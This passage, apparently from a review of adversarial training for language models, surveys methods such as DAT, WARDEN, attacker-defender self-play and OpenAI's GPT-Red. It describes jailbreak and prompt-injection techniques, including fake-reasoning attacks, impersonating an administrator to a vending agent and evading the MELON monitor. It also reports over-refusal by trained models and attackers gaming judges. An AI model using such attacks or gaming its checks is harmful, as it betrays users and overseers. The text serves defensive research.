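Nearly all of DAT's improvement was against the inpainting attack. Against the other attacks, it did about as well as continuous training alone. DAT's training prompts were also produced by inpainting, so the attack was held out for the other models but not for DAT. The test requests were new, so DAT learned more than a list of prompts, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against natural-sounding prompts from a different source. Hu and colleagues use past-tense and translated requests to introduce the problem, but they didn't test either kind.

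They do give some evidence that inpainting finds general weaknesses. Inpainting prompts that worked on Llama-3 8B also worked on five other models, including two trained to resist attacks, much more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did. Hu and colleagues call such prompts data-specific, because they exploit something that models learn from similar data. GCG's strings are model-specific and tend to fail on other models. MixAT trained its model on model-specific attacks, which may be why the model did so badly against inpainting.

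### Both parts are needed

Two rows in the table each leave out one part of DAT. When trained with the perturbations but not the diffusion prompts, the model resisted Best-of-N completely but failed on 88% of requests under inpainting. When trained with the diffusion prompts but not the perturbations, it failed on 23% under inpainting and 88% under Best-of-N. An attacker who could choose between the attacks would therefore have succeeded on 88% of requests in either case. Only the combination lowered this figure to 36%, as expected if the two parts address different errors.

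Filtering the prompts also affects how well the model resists attacks. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 best of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 worst, and compared the two at equal levels of compliance with harmless requests. The model trained on the best prompts resisted inpainting on 78% of requests, and the one trained on the worst resisted it on 39%. Training on a single good prompt for each behaviour gave 46%, which was still higher than training on the 16 worst.

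Using more prompts for each behaviour also helped. As the number rose from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. In the main comparison, which also used 16 prompts, the rate was 32%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the models came from different points on the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. The runs with varying numbers of prompts had XSTest scores of about 40%, while the model in the main comparison scored 46.4%. A model that refuses more harmless requests will usually refuse more attacks as well. The fall from 54% to 22% is still good evidence that more prompts help, because the XSTest score stayed about the same across those runs.

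### Giving harder examples more weight

Like feedback training, these methods optimise an average, so rare failures have little influence. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) weight the average towards harder examples. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the inner search unchanged and can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

Let P be the distribution that gives every training example the same weight. WARDEN considers every other distribution Q within a set distance of P and trains on the one with the highest average loss:

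min_θ max_Q E_Q[L], where KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ε

The permitted distributions form a "ball" around P, and ε is its radius. (The full objective also subtracts a small multiple of the divergence to keep the calculation stable.) The worst distribution in the ball has a simple form. It gives example i, with loss Lᵢ, a weight proportional to

e^(Lᵢ/τ)

where τ is a positive number that depends on the radius. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one puts most of the weight on the hardest examples.

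Suppose a batch has four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. A plain average gives each a weight of 25%. The hardest example's weight rises to 33% when τ = 5 and 71% when τ = 1. In the researchers' tests on one model, Mistral-7B, a radius of about 0.1 worked best. That radius would limit the hardest example's weight to about 46%. Larger radii made the model less robust, probably because training depended on too few examples.

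WARDEN helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 44% with CAPO alone to 21% when WARDEN recalculated τ at every step. The model still answered 95% of a set of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

Gains on stronger baselines are harder to interpret. Adding the same version of WARDEN to CAT on Llama-3 8B lowered the average from 6.25% to 4.5%. But the 6.25% came from a CAT model that Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves, and one that other researchers had already released scored 1.25%. The two CAT models therefore differed by more than the apparent effect of WARDEN. Most of the tests also used only 40 requests, so each request counted for 2.5 percentage points.

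Reweighting can't add missing prompts to the training set. If a prompt is absent, P gives it a probability of zero, and any Q that gave it more would have an infinite KL divergence from P and so lie outside the ball, whatever the radius. WARDEN can therefore raise a past-tense prompt's weight from 0.1% to 5% only if the set contains one. It changes how training uses R_emp, but the gap between R_emp and R_pop still depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples gives no guarantee against substantially different attacks.

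To fill that gap, a developer needs new kinds of prompt, and diffusion models are only one source. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) break known jailbreaks down into reusable "skills" and train the model on varied combinations of them. They report that a small number of skills from earlier attacks can explain most of what new attacks do. They also report that covering more skills improves robustness to unseen attacks, while adding data alone is not enough. This is encouraging, but the training set would still lack any attack that relied on a new skill.

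### The cost in over-refusal

A model can lower its adversarial loss by learning to recognise harm or simply by refusing more often. The harmless conversations and KL penalties in these methods are meant to discourage needless refusals, but they only work for the kinds of harmless request they cover.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a request for bomb-making instructions that used the same polite wording. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

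Standard tests of ability had not revealed this. Researchers usually run multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without the chat template, the text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The R2D2 model refused far more often with the template, which would be present in real use. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations used the template to test safety but not ability, so a model could appear both robust and useful even if it was not both under the same conditions.

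DAT also makes models comply with fewer harmless requests. Llama-3 8B's compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. Its MMLU score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed this. Continuous training alone reduced this model's compliance by the same amount, so DAT's extra robustness to inpainting came with no further loss of compliance. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT did reduce compliance more than continuous training alone. Compliance fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with continuous training and to 46.4% with DAT.

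The measured drop in compliance with harmless requests depends heavily on which requests the test includes. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their latent-trained Llama-3 8B complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones. The version they released scored 44.4% on XSTest in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The high score for circuit breakers is no more reliable, because that method's training data included XSTest.

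Zhang and colleagues describe over-refusal with WARDEN as an occasional exception. Their example is a Llama-3 8B model that resisted every attack but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests, down from 100%. Their results include a worse case on Zephyr 7B, where adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced the average attack success rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

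Developers can adjust this trade-off. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the strength of the attacks and the value of β on a small Google model, they got models ranging from robust but useless to slightly more capable and less robust than the original. Hu and colleagues varied similar settings and found that DAT resisted inpainting better than earlier methods at every level of compliance they tried. But near the original model's level of compliance, DAT was only about as robust as those methods, which had stopped inpainting on just 6% to 23% of requests in the main comparison.

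## Training attacker and defender together

An attacker model can run the inner search of adversarial training in place of gradient steps. Because it writes ordinary text, the developer doesn't have to rely on resistance to perturbed embeddings carrying over to real prompts. But an attacker model learns the weaknesses of a particular target. Training the target on its attacks removes those weaknesses, and most of the attacks then stop working. Researchers have therefore tried training the attacker at the same time as the target, which they then call the defender.

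### Why attacks go stale

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment at Meta, fine-tuned two copies of a 65-billion-parameter model in alternation over four rounds, one as attacker and one as target. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on earlier ones that had worked, and the target answered them. One reward model scored each answer for safety and another scored it for helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target on its own answers that were both safe and helpful.

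The table shows the share of prompts that drew unsafe answers.

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In the second round, the target failed on 10.1% of the fixed prompts but on 31.9% of the attacker's new ones, so the fixed test made the target look about three times as safe. By the fourth round, the attacker could no longer match the target's improvement, and the researchers stopped because they could not collect enough new training data.

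Attacks that did not adapt lost their effect sooner. GCG's suffixes drew the most unsafe answers in the first round, but they became less successful after the target's first round of safety training.

The safety reward model that produced these figures had also selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller improvement on the fixed prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

Training only the attacker can make its attacks repetitive. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained an attacker against a frozen defender and found that 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When they trained the defender too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. A frozen defender doesn't change, so training keeps rewarding the attacker for exploiting the same weakness.

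They also trained a defender alone, on a fixed set of attacks. It soon resisted nearly all of them, but it still gave harmful answers to 51% of a separate set of jailbreaks. A defender trained alongside an attacker did so for 27%. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B, which gave harmful answers to 74% of them before this training.

### A game between two models

Liu and colleagues describe joint training as a game. The attacker A writes a prompt x, the defender D writes an answer y, and a judge gives the answer a reward r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to make the average reward as high as possible, and the attacker tries to make it as low as possible:

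min_A max_D E[r(x, y)]

The game is zero-sum, which means that one side gains exactly what the other loses.

In the trained version, the attacker starts each round with a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. It rewrites a harmful seed to hide its purpose and a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender earns points for giving a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful request and for not refusing a harmless one. It loses points for doing the opposite, and the attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping the seed's original intent. A single model plays both parts, with different instructions for each, and reasons privately before each move.

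A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can use either role play or translation, and that a defender can guard against only one of them at a time. An attack succeeds 10% of the time when the defender is guarding against it and 60% otherwise. At the equilibrium, each side chooses between the two at random with equal probability, and 35% of attacks succeed. If the attacker always used role play, the defender would always guard against it, and the success rate would drop to 10%.

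As this example shows, an equilibrium need not be safe, and training may not reach one. If each side always adopts the best reply to the other's latest move, they can cycle forever. The defender guards against role play, so the attacker switches to translation. The defender then guards against translation instead, and the attacker switches back to role play.

### What the equilibrium theorem covers

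Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of their own game is safe because the defender can always refuse. They assume that an unsafe answer scores −1 and a refusal scores at least 0. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and lower the average reward to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore have a safe answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

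This guarantee would be much stronger than any that testing on a list of attacks could give, but it depends on several conditions. The theorem describes an end point and, as Liu and colleagues point out, does not show that training reaches it. The theorem also counts an answer as safe if the judge accepts it, so the guarantee does not cover jailbreaks that fool the judge.

The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt, but a language model samples its answers. A defender that scored 1 on 90% of its answers to a prompt and −1 on the other 10% would average 0.8. That is better than the 0 it would get for refusing, so the proof would not rule out such a defender.

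The proof has a further gap concerning over-refusal, because it relies on comparing the defender with one that refuses everything. To bring the theorem closer to what they trained, Liu and colleagues restate the game with a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and they say that the proof still applies. But that rule excludes the defender that refuses everything, so the argument works only if some permitted defender can answer every harmless request and still respond safely to every harmful one, however cleverly the attacker disguises it. Researchers are using adversarial training to try to find out whether a real model can do this.

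### Why the rewards need not sum to zero

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. An attacker that learns to do this gives the defender little practice against jailbreaks.

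The AdvGame method rewards the attacker and the defender each for getting a particular kind of answer. In this method, a deflection is a response that withholds harmful help but offers safe information on a related subject.

| Original request | The defender's aim | The attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Make the defender comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Make the defender deflect |

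Gibberish helps neither the attacker nor the defender. The attacker can succeed only by making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request always does worse than one that preserves it.

Each side then has its own objective, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting model:

attacker: maximise E[R_A] − β × KL(A ‖ A₀)

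defender: maximise E[R_D] − β × KL(D ‖ D₀)

The game would be zero-sum only if R_A were always equal to −R_D.

Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe by definition, so it should not also be the defender.

Instead of scoring answers one at a time, their judge compares two and picks the better one, a task that language models do more reliably. For each request, the attacker writes two versions, and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each, and the defender trains on those choices. The judge then compares the two winning answers to decide which attack did better, and the attacker trains on that choice. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the winner, minus the amount by which it has raised that of the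 loser. The loss is

log(1 + e^(−βh))

This falls from 0.69 to 0.31 as βh rises from 0 to 1, so training makes winners more likely relative to losers.

### How much the trained attacker contributes

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and tested each version of Qwen2.5-7B on three public sets of jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
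|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the full method, the attacks and answers come from a running average of each model's recent weights, which makes training steadier. Removing this averaging worsened results the most, followed by changing the judge. Training the attacker to beat the defender roughly halved failures on WildJailbreak and cut them by about a third on Do Anything Now, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The untrained attacker still wrote new versions of every request, which probably taught the defender a good deal.

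The success rates of attacks aimed directly at the defender also fell, from 45.0% to 7.2% for PAIR and from 61.6% to 25.3% for GCG. GCG remained more successful, probably because the penalty keeps the attacker's prompts close to ordinary text, so the defender never trained against strings of odd tokens.

Over-refusal depended on the model and the test. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 94.4% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, but Llama 3.1 8B answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%. On XSTest, however, Llama's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

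Liu and colleagues' method, which trains one model in a zero-sum game, did less well when Paulus and colleagues tested it. On Qwen2.5-7B, they found that it lowered PAIR's success rate only from 45.0% to 37.2%, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 30.5% to 18.5%. The two studies also report different rates for the original model, so part of the disagreement must come from how each ran and judged the attack.

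Both methods train the defender on single messages, which may do little to protect it against attacks spread over several turns. Liu and colleagues' training cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B from 21.8% to 10.8%, but a multi-turn attack still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

### Training the judge as well

If the judge stays fixed while the attacker and defender improve, it has to assess answers less and less like the ones its developers had in mind, and either player can learn to exploit its mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge too. The models take turns training, first the attacker, then the defender, then the judge, while the other two stay fixed.

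The judge sorts the defender's answers, which earn −1 if they are unsafe, 0 if they are plain refusals, and 1 if they are both safe and helpful. The attacker earns its reward from several defenders at once and loses points for repeating itself.

The judge learns from prompts and answers that the attacker and defender produce. Several outside models vote on whether each answer is safe, and others assess whether it is useful. Without these labels, the judge's standards could shift as the attacker and defender change. The outside models may still share an error, which the judge would then learn.

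Tan and colleagues started with 200 harmful requests and nine ways to disguise them. Over 16 iterations, their 14-billion-parameter attacker raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 21.8% to 67.8%. After ten iterations, the defender, which was the same size as the attacker, failed on 4.6% of JailbreakBench's attacks, down from 31.5%. Its scores on mathematics, science and programming hardly changed.

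The judge's accuracy also rose steadily on a test of 3,000 answers. However, the test included only answers on which two labelling methods agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the unclear cases, where a judge is most likely to go wrong.

### GPT-Red's threat model and tools

None of these experiments involved a leading commercial model or an agent with tools. OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in July 2026, involved both. Its training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI had trained attackers with reinforcement learning before, including one that targeted its browser agent, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

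A threat model sets out what an attacker can know and do. In GPT-Red's threat model for indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger who can plant text where an agent will read it. GPT-Red may replace one tool output, such as a single search result, or edit a few unimportant files, such as downloaded market reports. It may not edit trusted instruction files or change how a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. A real attacker would often have to guess these, so the defender faces a somewhat harder test than it would in real use.

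GPT-Red can also practise by writing a draft attack to a file and passing it to a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool reports the defender's actions and a judge's rating, and GPT-Red edits the draft. It can also write programs that try many variants at once. In one exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues tested this tool with an attacker that had no special training. For the same number of queries, revising a draft worked better than making independent attempts, most clearly when the attacker had many queries. In 2023, PAIR's attackers had gained little from long conversations, perhaps because they were weaker models and less able to learn from a failed attempt.

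### One training iteration

Each iteration of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The program discards the practice runs.
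4. The program checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. It checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task, then computes the rewards.
7. It updates the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise reviews of a restaurant, and an attacker can rewrite one review to try to make the agent email the user's calendar to a stranger. The agent, as the defender, succeeds if it ignores the attacker's instruction and writes a good summary. If it ignores the instruction but writes a useless summary, both sides fail, so the game is not zero-sum. Wallace and colleagues still often use opposite rewards for direct prompt injections, where a program can check whether the defender broke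 a rule.

### Checking that an attack is valid

An attacker rewarded for causing failures will also try to cheat, for example by rewriting part of the record that no outsider could reach. The program can require an attack to match the format of the tool output it replaces or to stay within a set length. It uses both ordinary code and language models to reject invalid attacks.

For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker could get a high score by writing harmful material itself and asking the defender to translate it, but the translation would give a user no new information, so the program rejects such attacks. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

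Attackers still find ambiguous cases. In one task, a rule banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although the rule's author presumably had emoji and similar symbols in mind. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities, and that errors of this kind prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

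### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

GPT-Red needs many realistic situations to attack. OpenAI creates them by converting tasks it already uses to train its models' abilities, in which an agent might search the web, read email, check a calendar or edit code. In the converted version, the program interrupts the agent at one point and lets the attacker change what the agent reads next.

This lets the supply of attack tasks grow as developers add new kinds of ordinary task, and the program can use the original task's test of success to penalise a defender that becomes useless. OpenAI also built versions with images, in which the attacker might replace a scanned document or an advertisement on a web page. A replacement document must still contain the facts the user needs.

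The tasks for direct prompt injections are different, and extend a 2026 dataset called IH-Challenge (IH stands for instruction hierarchy). The defender gets an instruction from its developer, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker tries to make the defender break it by writing a message with lower authority. A program can check whether the defender followed most of these instructions, without a language model as judge.

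### Several defenders

An early OpenAI attacker often suffered mode collapse when trained against a single defender. OpenAI fixed this by training against many defenders with different strengths. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker does better if it first probes each defender for weaknesses.

To see whether this happened, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often worked on only some of the others, which suggests that the attacker had adjusted them to individual models.

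They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to collapse. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found with much smaller models.

### Trained attackers and frozen attackers

The main evidence for joint training is a controlled experiment on IH-Challenge. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model working from a prompt, a frozen model that could also try out attacks on the defender, and a model that learned during training. They measured how well each copy resisted direct prompt injections in separate tests.

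The copy that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. During training, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist that strategy. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later.

Two models trained together could also cycle, with the attacker forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones. To check for this, the researchers tested attackers saved at different points in training against defenders saved at different points. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against both old and new defenders, so the attacker had not simply cycled.

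The experiment covered only direct prompt injection and a smaller model, but its result is in the same direction as those of Liu and colleagues and of Paulus and colleagues, who used different models, rewards and judges. Training against an attacker that also learns seems to make the defender more robust, though the gain varies with the test.

### GPT-Red as an attacker

GPT-Red's first test outside its training tasks used scenarios from the late-2025 prompt-injection contest. According to OpenAI's announcement, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human contestants had done so in 13%. Part of the difference comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the human contestants when it could not query the defender, and considerably better when it could.

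GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first on ten new tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT-5.5 then got stuck on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each model had three runs, so the result is suggestive but imprecise.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the live agent. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a costly new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, but it shows that attacks practised in a simulation can work on a live system.

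### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before it used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 did not take part in the game. By then, GPT-Red had already learned to beat GPT-5.6's predecessors.

The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in what they held back from its training:

- **Stronger attacks.** The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded over repeated trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
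- **New datasets.** They held back one dataset from each main area, such as web search.
- **A new area.** They left all coding-agent tasks out of this part of the training.

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests, so in the worst case just under half succeeded. The held-out coding tasks are the best test of how it handles new situations, because it had not practised resisting attacks there. But all the attacks came from GPT-Red, so they may share features that GPT-5.6 had learned to recognise.

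MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that over 90% of a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on the original GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

The researchers then had GPT-Red develop new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios, and let it practice against the model. On average, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could adjust to the new model. The result is not directly comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which was the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, rather than the share of attempts that worked. The Decoder puts the remaining rate at about 3.8% and points out that successes accumulate over many attempts. At that rate, 1,000 similar attempts would produce about 38 successes. However, the test left out the other safeguards that surround a model in a finished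 product.

GPT-5.6 resisted all the original human attacks from the contest, after the researchers corrected one grading error. Those attacks were written for earlier models, so this result is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist attacks the same people wrote for it.

Resistance to fake-reasoning attacks improved the most. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and these attacks imitate the style of that reasoning, so the model mistakes the attacker's text for a conclusion it has already reached. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks in a test set, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the technique, and another team found a very similar one at around the same time, so at least in this case, the automated search found a weakness that human attackers could find too.

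Such figures depend heavily on the choice of attacks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, while its failure rate on the fake-reasoning set was about 80 times as high, at 4.1%.

### How far to trust the results

OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender and ran these tests. GPT-Red or related models wrote the attacks in most of them, including five of the six tests of direct prompt injection. The sixth, Tensor Trust, and the human attacks from the contest came from outside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 also improved on Tensor Trust, so the robustness extends beyond GPT-Red's own attacks, but there is less evidence for other attackers.

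It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, and a more capable model may be better at noticing suspicious instructions even without special training. Models since GPT-5.2 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The smaller experiment with frozen and learning attackers separates these effects better than any comparison between products.

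A model could also have become more robust by refusing more or by ignoring useful information from its tools. OpenAI says it checked for this with tests of over-refusal and general ability and found no loss. Earlier methods had shown no loss on one such test but a loss on another, so the choice of test matters here too.

GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks that take several turns and on jailbreaks that seek harmful content. The prompt injection figures are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-5.6 would resist a user who works towards dangerous information over a long conversation. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is still not very good at back-and-forth attacks, which human attackers manage easily.

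Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the results looked very promising but that human expertise would remain important. People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and one of OpenAI's methods is to give GPT-Red such an attack and have it search for variations.

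## Attackers who adapt to the defence, and retraining after release

A developer who tests a defence on published jailbreaks designs the defence after seeing the attacks. Once the product is on sale, attackers design their attacks after seeing the defence. Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. Then

max_a min_d S(a, d) ≤ min_d max_a S(a, d)

The left side is the success rate when the defender chooses last, and the right side is the rate when the attacker does. In the earlier example of a defender who can guard against role play or translation but not both, the left side is 10% and the right side is 60%.

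A defence can stop every known attack and still be easy to beat. Suppose 2% of all the ways to word a request get past a defence. Its developer trained it on 50 known attacks and it now blocks all of them, so no attack succeeds when the developer tests it on those 50. An attacker who tries wordings at random would still need only 50 attempts on average, and one who learns from each refusal may need far fewer.

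### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who design or tune their attacks for a particular defence. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

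The researchers used four families of attack, each of which repeatedly proposes attacks, scores them and uses the best to propose more. The gradient-based attack was GCG, which they tried on only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model had 32 sessions per case, with five tries in each. It received the defended system's answer and a score after every try, and the researchers updated its weights from the results. The search attack kept a pool of promising attacks, which one language model rewrote while another scored and criticised the results. For the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, watching the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text.

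| Defence | How it works | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model may trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
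| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 95% |

Attackers can use knowledge of a defence to defeat it, as a search attack on the defence MELON shows. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the instruction for them must have come from the tool output rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the researchers included a description of how MELON works, the attack added a condition asking the model to ignore the malicious instruction if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose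 to 95%.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. The figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the defences. On a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. But hundreds of people working in parallel are a larger effort than one search, and the comparison predates GPT-Red.

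### The defences trained on attacks

The results for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the most relevant to adversarial training, because all three try to make the model itself robust. The reinforcement-learning attacker jailbroke the Circuit Breakers model on every HarmBench request. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it is working on. The same kind of attacker got it to print a chosen phrase in every case, usually by making the text look like an instruction from the system. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection against agents, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting.

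According to the researchers, the same thing happened with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, failed as soon as attackers adapted. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step made the classifiers robust, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. The results are therefore strong evidence against training once on a stored collection of attacks, but weaker evidence against methods that keep searching during training, such as continuous adversarial training or GPT-Red, which the study did not include. Searching during training does not guarantee robustness, since R2D2 did so and still failed on past-tense requests.

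### How much an attack costs

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes that attackers have plenty of computing power. The researchers asked whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it would be. They accept that some security systems work because breaking them takes too much computation, but they distinguish a cipher that no existing computer could break from a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day.

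Raising the attacker's cost can still be useful. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, argue that formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so the realistic aim for most defences is to make attacks harder and more expensive. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If an attack costs C to find and succeeds with probability p on each of N targets, it pays when

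N × p × g > C

where g is the gain from each success. Suppose a prompt injection costs $5,000 to find and works 1% of the time. Against a single agent, a success would have to be worth more than $500,000. If the attacker can plant the same text where 10,000 agents will read it, $50 per success is enough. Higher costs therefore deter attacks on one target much better than attacks that work on many.

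Someone who wants harmful help can also switch to a weaker model. In the tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the jailbreak attempts, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. If all four models can help with the same task, the attacker only has to jailbreak the easiest one. Switching models is less of a concern for prompt injection, because the attacker can't choose which model the victim's agent uses.

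### Gemini before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini as an agent that reads a user's email or calendar. The attacker sends an email or shares a calendar event containing hidden instructions meant to make the agent pass on private information from the conversation, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work in many different conversations. The researchers developed each text on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on another.

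TAP, which prunes and revises prompts, succeeded almost every time in nearly all settings against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defence, and an attacker could find a highly effective text for less than $10. Shi and colleagues then added eight defences, one at a time, and compared adaptive attacks, developed against the defended model, with attacks developed against the undefended model. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight, the attack developed against the undefended model worked better. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gave the adaptive search poor feedback without removing the weakness. A developer who ran only adaptive attacks would have overestimated the defence in those eight cases.

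Google added adversarial training for Gemini 2.5. The researchers collected thousands of successful attacks and generated a safe response to each by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept the responses that ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked, then fine-tuned the model on them. They also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. The table shows the success rate of the best attack text each method found.

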